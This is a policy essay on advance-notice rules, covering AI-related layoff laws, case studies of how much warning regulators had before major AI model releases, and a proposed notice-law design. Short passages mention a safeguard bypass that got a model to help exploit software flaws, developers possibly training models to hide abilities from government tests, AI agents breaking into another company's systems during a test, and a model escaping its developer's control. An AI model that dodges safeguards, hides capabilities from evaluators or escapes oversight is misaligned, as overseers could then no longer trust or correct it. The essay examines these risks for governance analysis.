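The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Giella reports that Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and that a House version followed in June 2026. The data could help forecasters and lawmakers, but the bill would not give workers notice before a layoff.

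California went further than Congress when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026. The law applies to layoffs, relocations and closures that AI or other automation causes "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing jobs, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The employer's notice must have a heading that identifies it as a technology displacement notice, and must give the number, occupation and location of the jobs, the functions the employer will automate, and the type of system that will perform them. The state must publish summaries of these notices and a statewide total every quarter.

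The law leaves the 60-day notice period, the size thresholds and the penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Its text sets no separate penalty for an employer that gives notice on time but leaves out AI. It also names no start date. Under California's usual rule, it would take effect on January 1, 2027, but Giella gives July 2027.

Earlier versions of the bill would have required more of employers. One required 90 days' notice when AI displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. By June 2026, the notice period had fallen to 60 days and the threshold had risen to 50 workers, but the bill still covered contractors and public employers, and it would have given many displaced workers the first chance at other jobs in the company. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business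 association, objected that employers would have heavier duties for AI-related layoffs than for economic layoffs of the same size. That difference would have given employers another reason to attribute layoffs to something other than AI.

The June version covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by automation, so an employer could avoid it by naming almost any second cause. The Assembly committee proposed the broader wording that became law and moved the duty into California's existing layoff-notice act. The final law offers workers less but is harder to avoid.

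Connecticut has required layoff notices to address AI since October 2026, Giella reports. In New York, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would write the disclosure into the layoff-notice law itself, which would settle whether it is mandatory. The legislature has passed a separate bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and operations, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it.

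### Notice of deployment

California's SB 7 (2025) came closer to a deployment notice. It would have required employers to tell workers at least 30 days before first using an automated system to make decisions about them, such as whom to promote, discipline or fire. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* (2025) notes that job applicants would have received notice too. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and in his veto message, quoted by HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools".

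Its successor, SB 947, became law on the same day as SB 951. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and requires a person to check the decision when the system was the main basis for it. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) shows that by March the bill required employers to give notice after they had used the system. Such a notice comes too late to help a worker prepare for a decision, though the worker can use it to challenge one.

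Neither bill would have covered a system that only takes over workers' tasks. Suppose a bank's call center employs 160 people. The bank introduces an AI agent on March 1, decides in August that it needs 80 fewer staff, and lays them off on December 1. The deadlines would be:

| Rule | What the employer must announce | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Canada Labour Code, if the staff have a union | The new technology | November 1 of the previous year |
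| California SB 7 (vetoed) | A system that makes decisions about workers | None, unless the system also rates the staff |
| New York layoff notice | The layoff, with a checkbox for automation | September 2 |
| California SB 951 | The layoff and AI's part in it | October 2 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The layoff and AI's part in it | October 2 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (proposed) | AI-related layoffs, in a report to the government | No advance notice |

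The Canadian notice would come 13 months before the layoffs, but the bank might not know then whether it would cut anyone, so staff would have to guess whether they would lose their jobs. The October notice is certain and names the people affected. Learning that AI caused the layoff could persuade some of them to train for other work instead of applying to another call center, but it would not give them any more notice.

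If the New York Fed's figures are a guide, most deployment notices would not precede a layoff, so workers who received every notice would soon learn to ignore them. To limit this, Frazier proposes amending the WARN Act to require notice of AI adoption only when it is widespread, and only in industries where automation threatens many jobs. The information would go to officials, who could look for patterns across employers. Frazier would also lengthen layoff notice to 90 or even 120 days and lower the threshold to 25 workers.

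New York's proposed automation displacement protection act would tie the notice to actual job losses but make it more useful. National Law Review explains that employers would have to describe the tasks they planned to automate and name the system's supplier. Workers would get a 90-day transition with continued employment, equivalent wages or retraining. Willful violations could cost employers up to $10,000 a day.

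None of these layoff rules covers an employer that stops hiring. A company that gives its entry-level translation work to an AI system may lay off no one, and the people it would have hired never learn of the decision. The June version of SB 951 would have made employers report such permanent hiring stops to the state. The final law instead asks the state's employment department to report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028, and lets it recommend whether employers should have to give public notice.

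## How much warning governments and the public had before major AI releases

Some regulators had weeks to prepare for the major AI releases of the past few years, and others had no time. Companies chose most of these lead times, because the law rarely set one. Most of the known dates come from the companies, which seldom disclose when staff first used a model or when a government first got access to it.

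### Bard, TikTok Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and planned to launch it in the European Union that June. Google has its European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the lead in supervising how it handles personal data. The commission said it had learned of the launch date only recently and had received neither a detailed briefing nor Google's assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch and released Bard in the EU on July 13.

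The regulator used that month to get Google to give users more information and more control over their data, and to agree to report back after three months. EU privacy law did not entitle the regulator to this delay. Under that law, a company must assess high-risk data processing before starting, but must consult the regulator only if it can't reduce the risk enough. Google may have waited because it expected an investigation if it went ahead.

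The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of certain new features before launching them. In April 2024, TikTok introduced an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain, which rewarded users with points for watching videos and inviting friends. The European Commission feared the rewards would be addictive for children and said TikTok had launched them without first properly assessing the risks. It demanded the assessment on April 17, opened formal proceedings on April 22 and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok voluntarily suspended them two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

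The Commission had no lead time, but it could still act because TikTok was able to switch the feature off. That would not have been possible with a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

In the third case, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it experimental. It published the model card, which summarizes the model's safety tests and limitations, 22 days later, on April 16. Until then, people had to decide whether to rely on the model without seeing the card. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, would now forbid such a gap for a model above its computing threshold.

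### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that staff began using an early version of the model on February 24, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's internal systems. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on April 7, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. If a law had required 60 days' notice, Anthropic would have had to give it by February 6, before staff had started using the model widely and perhaps before the company knew how good it was at hacking.

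Some US officials knew about Mythos before April 7. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government on what the model could do. They included staff at the Commerce Department and CISA, the agency that helps protect banks, power plants and other critical services from cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The system card also lists government organizations among the outside testers. The dates of the briefings and tests are unknown.

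Not all agencies briefed on Anthropic's Mythos received access to it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency had received access but that CISA still had none two weeks after the announcement. The White House was negotiating wider federal use while the Pentagon, which was in a dispute with Anthropic, was trying to blacklist the company as a supply chain risk (Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)). Some of the delay was therefore unrelated to when Anthropic gave notice.

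Federal agencies' chief information officers received briefings on May 7 and 8, a month after the announcement, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). In June, Defense One (2026) reported that federal technology leaders were privately complaining that they had been told too little about how to use the model to scan for flaws. CISA was only then about to get access. These agencies had two months' warning and spent much of it waiting for the model or for instructions. The number of flaws they found or fixed is not public.

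Private partners benefited more from the time, though they and Anthropic found flaws much faster than maintainers could patch them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of this class for the general public, on June 9, 63 days after the announcement. Even if a flaw was reported on the first day, maintainers would have had well under the customary 90 days to fix it before the release.

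Fable 5 came with safeguards that block most hacking requests, so maintainers did not face a hard deadline on June 9. They had to finish before attackers got a comparable model without such safeguards. Nobody knew when that would be, but it may have been sooner than the announcement implied. The Next Web describes a demonstration by Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, in which eight much smaller models detected a bug that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. But recognizing a bug that someone has already found is probably easier than discovering it in a whole operating system.

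### Five months for Europe

Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was allowed to test Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait. In the spring, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA staff, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson responded that the EU would use its new enforcement powers in August to get access if necessary.

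Anthropic offered ENISA access to the model at the end of May, after meeting the Commission in San Francisco. The EU then had to set up a secure way to use it (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*), and the two sides had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. On September 10, 156 days after the April announcement, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA could not use (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

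About 102 of the 156 days came after Anthropic made the offer. Earlier notice would have shortened the wait only if the EU had used it to prepare a secure system and negotiate terms in advance. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, argued that the EU should be able to evaluate such models itself instead of asking a private American company for permission. It added that the US government could cut off access overnight, as it had just done.

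### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. In the weeks before, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), they and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours on this and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

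At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government order forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model. The order took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Customers had no warning, and Anthropic says it had none either.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders must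 rely mostly on Anthropic's account of what happened.

On that account, the government had weeks of access before the release and still acted three days after it. Its testers may have missed the bypass, or they may have found similar ones and thought them minor. Neither they nor Anthropic had an agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and they would not have had one even with more time to test. Anthropic has since begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

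During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that banks, universities and health systems had discovered that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier without warning. Even a few days' notice might have let them switch to another model, but a notice requirement that binds only developers would not have given them that time.

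### GPT-5.6 and the September releases

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26. It showed the government the models and its plans beforehand, but has not said when. At the government's request, it released the models that day only to a limited group of government-approved organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The administration reportedly cleared a general release 12 days later, so the public knew about the models for at least that long before getting them.

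OpenAI gave more warning of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. On August 6 it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Twenty-seven days after the announcement, on September 3, it released the model to selected organizations and promised wider access within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

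The August announcement described the danger but gave no release date. Hospitals could learn that more capable hacking tools were coming, but not whether they had three weeks or three months to prepare. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said Astra would be available "soon". Anyone who waited for a firmer date before preparing had at most two days to do so.

OpenAI probably made the most use of the 27 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tighter security around the model, new monitoring and further training. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the top GPT-5.6 model. During testing, Astra also found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. The maintainers could act on that information, but other defenders got only a general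 warning.

Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, received Astra with its full cyber abilities. OpenAI withheld those abilities from ordinary users, so the testers' head start continued after Astra's release on September 3. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported that ENISA also had access to Astra by September 10. ENISA got Astra within about a week of its release, but waited five months for Mythos.

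During a security test before Astra's release, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterward. Notice of a public release would not have warned Hugging Face, because the harm came from a test.

Less is known about Anthropic's next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) gives their release date as September 1, with Mythos 5.1 again limited to selected organizations.

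The dates for all eight releases are:

| Release | First internal use | Government told or given access | Affected people told | Released | Known lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard in the EU | Unknown | By mid-June 2023 | Unknown | July 13, 2023 | About 30 days for the regulator |
| TikTok Lite rewards | Unknown | No assessment before launch | At launch | April 2024 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown | Unknown | At release; model card on April 16 | March 25, 2025 | None for the public |
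| Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | Before April 7 | April 7 | April 7, to partners | 63 days before a similar model reached the public |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unknown | Weeks before release | Unknown | June 9, 2026 | Some weeks for US and British testers |
| GPT-5.6 | Unknown | Before June 26 | June 26 | June 26, to approved organizations | At least 12 days before general release |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September 1, 2026 | Unknown |
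| GPT-6 Astra | Before August 7 | By August 7 | August 7 | September 3, 2026, to selected organizations | 27 days, with no date given |

Only one row has an exact date for first internal use, so a regulator relying on public information alone would find it hard to enforce a duty based on that date.

### The White House framework in practice

Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies until August 1 to design its voluntary review. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was finished but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

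On August 4, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to discuss the framework for regulating AI models. According to Gao's (2026) report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, the administration told them that it would not test open-weight models for now and that only the companies attending would see the details. Three senior officials shared responsibility for the framework, but no single person or department was in charge.

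Even briefed companies did not know how long a review would take, how to approach the government or who would examine their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the administration to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. No report of its publication had appeared by early December.

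Conner had already criticized the framework in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The piece argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, all without authority from Congress. A president could use that power to favor a political ally or a company in which his family had invested. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to set the rules and courts to review such decisions.

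The administration says companies take part by choice. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government about Astra's delay. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the result to Yicai as a soft compliance system, in which a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

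The cases partly support each side. Anthropic needed the government's permission in June. The Commerce Secretary told the company in a June 30 letter that a license was "no longer required" to export the models or share them with foreigners, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Two weeks into those controls, OpenAI accepted a request to limit GPT-5.6, and it would have been reckless to assume that refusing would have no consequences. But both events came before the framework was finished. The delay of Astra, the best-documented release since then, looks more voluntary because OpenAI announced it itself and its own safety rules required stronger safeguards. No public evidence shows that the government ordered or approved Astra's release date.

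Secrecy makes the dispute hard to settle. The government has reasons to classify its tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities. That would not explain why the rest of the framework is secret, and Constantin reports that the framework is not classified. De Mooy suggests following older export rules, under which the government published the technical thresholds that triggered a review but kept its methods classified. De Mooy also proposes letting a company release its model when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. Companies would then have to give notice and wait, but would not need approval.

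The secrecy also limits who benefits from the lead time. De Mooy says about 100 organizations have approved early access, with no published criteria for joining them. A hospital outside the group can't tell whether a dangerous model is under review or when the review will end.

### What these cases leave unknown

These releases made the news because a model was unusually powerful or because something went wrong. Companies release many other models without dispute, possibly with more or less warning, so the eight cases cannot show how much notice is typical. Nearly all the 2026 evidence concerns two American companies, so it provides little information about smaller developers, Chinese developers or companies that publish their models' weights.

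They also can't show how much harm the warnings prevented. Once a maintainer patches a flaw, nobody can count the attacks that would have exploited it. Google might have improved Bard's privacy controls without the Irish regulator's objection, and OpenAI might have strengthened Astra's safeguards just as much without announcing its concerns. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar releases that differed mainly in the amount of notice, as the Swedish study of layoffs compared similar workers on either side of their 55th birthday.

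A more modest step, proposed by De Mooy, would be for the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Combined with a list of public releases, those figures would show how often the government had any lead time.

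## How a deployment notice could be designed, tested on one example

AI companies, researchers and think tanks have published several detailed plans for what developers should have to do before they deploy a powerful model. None of the six compared here specifies how many days before release developers should tell people about a model. But a notice law could borrow their proposals for whom to cover, what to report and who should receive the reports.

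### Which proposals are notice and which are approval

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan published in June 2026, comes closest to a notice duty. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would test the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend stronger safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. The law would set a deadline for the tests, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty.

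In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology review of OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) argues that this deadline would make the duty weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead.

The think tank Third Way wants an approval regime. Its August memo, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), proposes barring companies from releasing a model that fails a safety review. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could do the review, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access to the model before everyone else.

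In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) asks mainly for disclosure at the time of release. A developer would publish a system card with any model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. It would also publish a risk report every six months and give an independent evaluator access to its best models. Lawmakers could choose among several ways to stop dangerous releases. For example, an agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if the evaluator had too little time or found a significant risk of catastrophe. A release would be lawful until the agency or a court stepped in, so this is not quite an approval regime.

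Notice could also come much earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a process in which companies give notice of planned training runs and regulators later decide whether to authorize releases. Auditors would look for unreported training runs by sending coded challenges to random chips in large data centers. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with such a run. A company that refused to take part could lose access to the advanced chips it needs.

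Charnock and colleagues focus on internal use and want developers to report whenever that use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. A report could arrive after the change, so this is periodic disclosure rather than advance notice.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. A passage quoted by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, suggests that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The pause by itself would not warn anyone or require approval, and the company could sell the model in the meantime. Amodei separately wants the government to be able to block releases and internal uses that pose an unacceptable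 risk.

| Proposal | Trigger | Recipient | Content | Lead time | If the developer does not comply | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | Public release of a highly capable model | CAISI | Access for testing | A legal deadline, length not given | "Enforceable consequences", not specified | Notice with a waiting period |
| Sexton's memo | Release of a frontier model | CAISI or licensed auditors | Evidence that the model is safe | Until the model passes | Release is illegal | Approval |
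| Anthropic's framework | General release by a large developer | The public, an evaluator and an agency | Test results, risks and safeguards | None | Fines that rise with revenue; perhaps a ban on releases | Disclosure, with an optional power to block |
| Notice of training runs | A planned run above a compute threshold | The government | The plan, later a risk assessment | The length of training | Loss of access to chips | Notice that could become approval |
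| Charnock and colleagues' reports | A significant change in internal use, or 90 days | Regulators and evaluators; a summary for the public | Abilities, uses, safeguards and internal rules | None | No penalty of their own | Disclosure |
| Amodei's pause | A much more capable new model | None | None | 60 to 90 days before use in AI research | For Congress to set | Temporary ban on one use |

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the pause as an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026). The mathematician Häggström considers this far too short (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day pause would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because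 research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland gets similarly modest delays, but both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they are not independent. If they are roughly right, a few weeks' notice would do little to slow AI progress, and its value would have to come from what people did with the time.

### One model and two notices

Suppose a US developer earns $50 billion a year and has a new model that is much better than its last one at breaking into computer systems. The developer plans to use the model widely inside the company from January 25 and sell it to the public from April 1.

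The law in this example has two parts. At least 14 days before a major internal deployment, the developer must send CAISI a confidential notice. At least 30 days before general release, it must notify the groups that the model could affect. No study has tested these periods. They leave room for three weeks of government tests and two weeks of repairs before the affected groups hear about the release:

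| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 11 | The developer sends CAISI the internal-use notice |
| January 25 | Staff start using the model widely, and CAISI starts testing it |
| February 15 | CAISI reports its results to the developer |
| March 1 | The developer finishes its repairs |
| March 2 | The developer sends out the release notice |
| April 1 | The model goes on sale |

The law first has to define who owes notice. Anthropic's framework would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would include a startup that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing. The FRONTIER Act would not count that startup as a large developer.

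For those companies, training a new model should not be the only trigger for the duty to give notice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends regulating developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power it runs on. A developer might make an old model much more dangerous by giving it better hacking tools and letting it work for a week at a time.

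In this example, a developer owes an internal-use notice when an executive authorizes staff to use a materially more capable system for sensitive work, such as AI research or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. Small-scale testing does not require notice. The developer must compare the system with the last one it notified CAISI about, not the version just before it. Otherwise it could make a large improvement in 20 small steps and never owe notice.

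The thresholds also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Khan also warns that mandatory audits and tests could impose a costly barrier on startups that reach the frontier. High thresholds would postpone that cost until a company was large, and two notices should cost less than a yearly audit. These are inferences, since nobody has measured how such a duty would affect new companies. Some companies might also keep their spending just below $1 billion, much as merging companies have kept deals just below the reporting threshold.

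There is better evidence that the number of notices would be manageable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic's thresholds would probably cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. If each of these five introduced four major models a year, CAISI would receive 20 internal-use notices annually, about a tenth as many as the EPA receives for new chemicals.

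Testing the models would be harder than reading the notices. At three weeks each, 20 models would need 60 weeks of work, so two teams could handle them if the companies spread out their releases. If all five companies planned a release in the same month, CAISI would need five teams. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, or $750,000 per model if it did nothing else, and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. Khan argues that with that much money, the main constraint would be hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay more. The EPA's missed deadlines suggest this worry is justified.

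### The confidential notice before internal use

The January 11 notice would tell CAISI:

- which executive authorized the deployment, and when it starts;
- how the model's abilities differ from those of the company's public models;
- what work the model will do, and how long it will run without supervision;
- how many of the changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews, and how;
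- what safeguards are in place;
- which dangerous behaviors the company monitors, and how it will respond to them.

Four of these items (differences in ability, human review, safeguards, and monitoring) come from a short list that Charnock and colleagues consider especially useful and not too burdensome. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose similar information about how they use AI to develop new models.

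The answers need to be specific. CAISI could plan its tests if the developer wrote that the model had broken into 60 of 100 practice networks, compared with 20 for its predecessor, and would write code for up to eight hours without supervision. An answer such as "improved cybersecurity performance" would not help CAISI much.

CAISI would have two weeks to assemble a team with the right skills, arrange secure access and question the developer about its safeguards. It might find that nobody would be watching the monitoring system overnight and recommend a night shift. The developer could ignore the advice and still start on January 25, because the duty is only to give notice.

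A company might object that the notice could leak. Even if it contained no technical secrets, a competitor would learn that a strong new model was coming, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could push rivals to move faster. They recommend giving the public only a summary and sending the details to regulators through secure channels. The notice would not contain the model's weights, and CAISI could test the model on the developer's own computers. Anthropic would also require outsiders with access to dangerous versions of a model to protect those versions in proportion to the harm a theft could cause.

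Some evidence suggests that companies can share this kind of information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have let the evaluator METR examine their most capable internal models. But that access was voluntary, and it is not evidence of how well a government could protect a database of notices from foreign spies.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to hold the regulator accountable. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes reports that administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. When the White House kept its review framework secret, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* objected that Congress, independent experts and the public would have no say. The law could keep individual notices confidential but require CAISI to publish its testing standards and the yearly figures that De Mooy proposed.

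A more basic objection is that CAISI could find a serious danger and have no power to stop the model. Khan raises this objection to OpenAI's plan and points out that liability does not undo a catastrophe. The objection is strongest for internal use. If a model might escape its developer's control, hospitals and software maintainers can do little, and the developer may be the only one able to stop it.

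The government could use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June, but they are an unreliable substitute for a law written for the purpose. Evidence from mergers also suggests that notice changes companies' behavior mainly when an agency can enforce some other rule.

Congress could let CAISI extend the wait once, by 30 days, if it found a specific and serious danger in testing. CAISI would have to explain the finding to the developer, who could challenge it in court. After the extension, the developer could still deploy the model unless a court or another law prevented it, so deployment would not require CAISI's approval.

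### The notice before release

On March 2, the developer publishes a short notice giving the release date, the kinds of harm the model makes easier and the main safeguards. The developer also sends a more detailed version to organizations that can warn hospitals, power companies and other likely targets. Sexton supports a White House plan for a national center to share information about AI threats. Such a center could pass these warnings on.

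If the developer finds a flaw in someone else's software, it should report the flaw to the maintainers immediately and not wait for March 2. The maintainers then learn from the general notice how soon more people will be able to search for similar flaws.

| Recipient | What it learns | What it can do before April 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Which kinds of systems face the greatest new risk | Warn their operators and answer questions |
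| Hospital security team | Remote-login systems will be easier to attack | Update them, disconnect those it does not need and schedule extra staff |
| Software maintainer | The release date, with any known flaws reported separately | Fix the worst flaws and find people to review new reports |
| Business customer | The old model will close on May 1, and a trial version of the new one is available | Test its product and ask for more time if it fails |

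Thirty days will not be enough for everyone, because maintainers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw. The developer would still need safeguards that stop most users from exploiting flaws that haven't been fixed. Workers would have to get their notice from their own employers.

Some companies may say that a month is too long in such a fast-moving industry. Sexton notes that frontier models come out every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. That comparison counts more against an approval regime than against this design, because here the 30 days end whether or not CAISI has finished its work. The public also had about a month's warning of GPT-6 Astra and two months' warning of a model like Mythos. Two releases are too few to show that every company could give a month's notice, but they weaken the objection.

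The delay could also help foreign competitors. A US law could cover a foreign company that sells its model to Americans, but it would be hard to enforce against one that publishes weights from abroad. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's answer that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. That answer is a judgment about the size of the lead rather than a finding about notice, and Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the years of delay that safety may require. A 30-day notice would use up much less of the lead, but nobody knows how many customers a company would lose in the meantime.

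Notice matters more when an American company publishes a model's weights, because the company cannot take them back. Khan adds that the developer can't see how people use the model after they download it. The law should therefore treat the first publication of a model's weights as a new release, even if customers have already used the model through a paid service. Smaller open-weight developers would fall below the spending and revenue thresholds. Covering them would give defenders more warning but would also require notice from many harmless projects.

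An open-weight developer might also argue that a compulsory wait violates its freedom of speech. Mark and Scher (2025) examine the same argument against approval rules in *Governing AI R&D*. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export encryption software. A federal district court agreed that software could be speech, but the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the US Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept an approval system with proper procedures.

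If so, a fixed 30-day wait should be easier to defend, because no official decides whether the developer may publish. But a notice law would also compel the company to describe its model, which raises a separate free-speech question. Limiting the notice to safety facts and keeping sensitive details confidential would help with that question. These replies rest on legal reasoning rather than a court ruling on an AI notice law.

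### Changes of plan and emergencies

A notice can become outdated before April 1. The developer would have three days to report an important change, such as newly discovered abilities, weaker safeguards or the theft of the model. If the change put a new group at risk, that group would get at least 14 days' warning before release. If the developer discovered on March 25 that the model could also disrupt water treatment plants, the developer would have to notify the plants' operators and delay the release until at least April 8.

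The developer could postpone the release without restarting the 30 days, as long as it announced the new date at least a week ahead. But the notice would expire 90 days after the original release date. Without this limit, companies could keep a routine notice in force all year, as New York City employers can with hiring software. While the model remained in internal use, the developer would update CAISI every 90 days.

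An emergency exception should cover only the urgent use. If intruders broke into the developer's network on January 15 and the new model was its best tool for finding them, the company could use it for that purpose immediately, as long as it told CAISI within 24 hours what it was doing and why. Other internal uses would still have to wait until January 25. A company could similarly release an urgent repair that made an existing model safer. A competitor's surprise launch would not qualify. As under the WARN Act, the company would have to prove that the exception applied.

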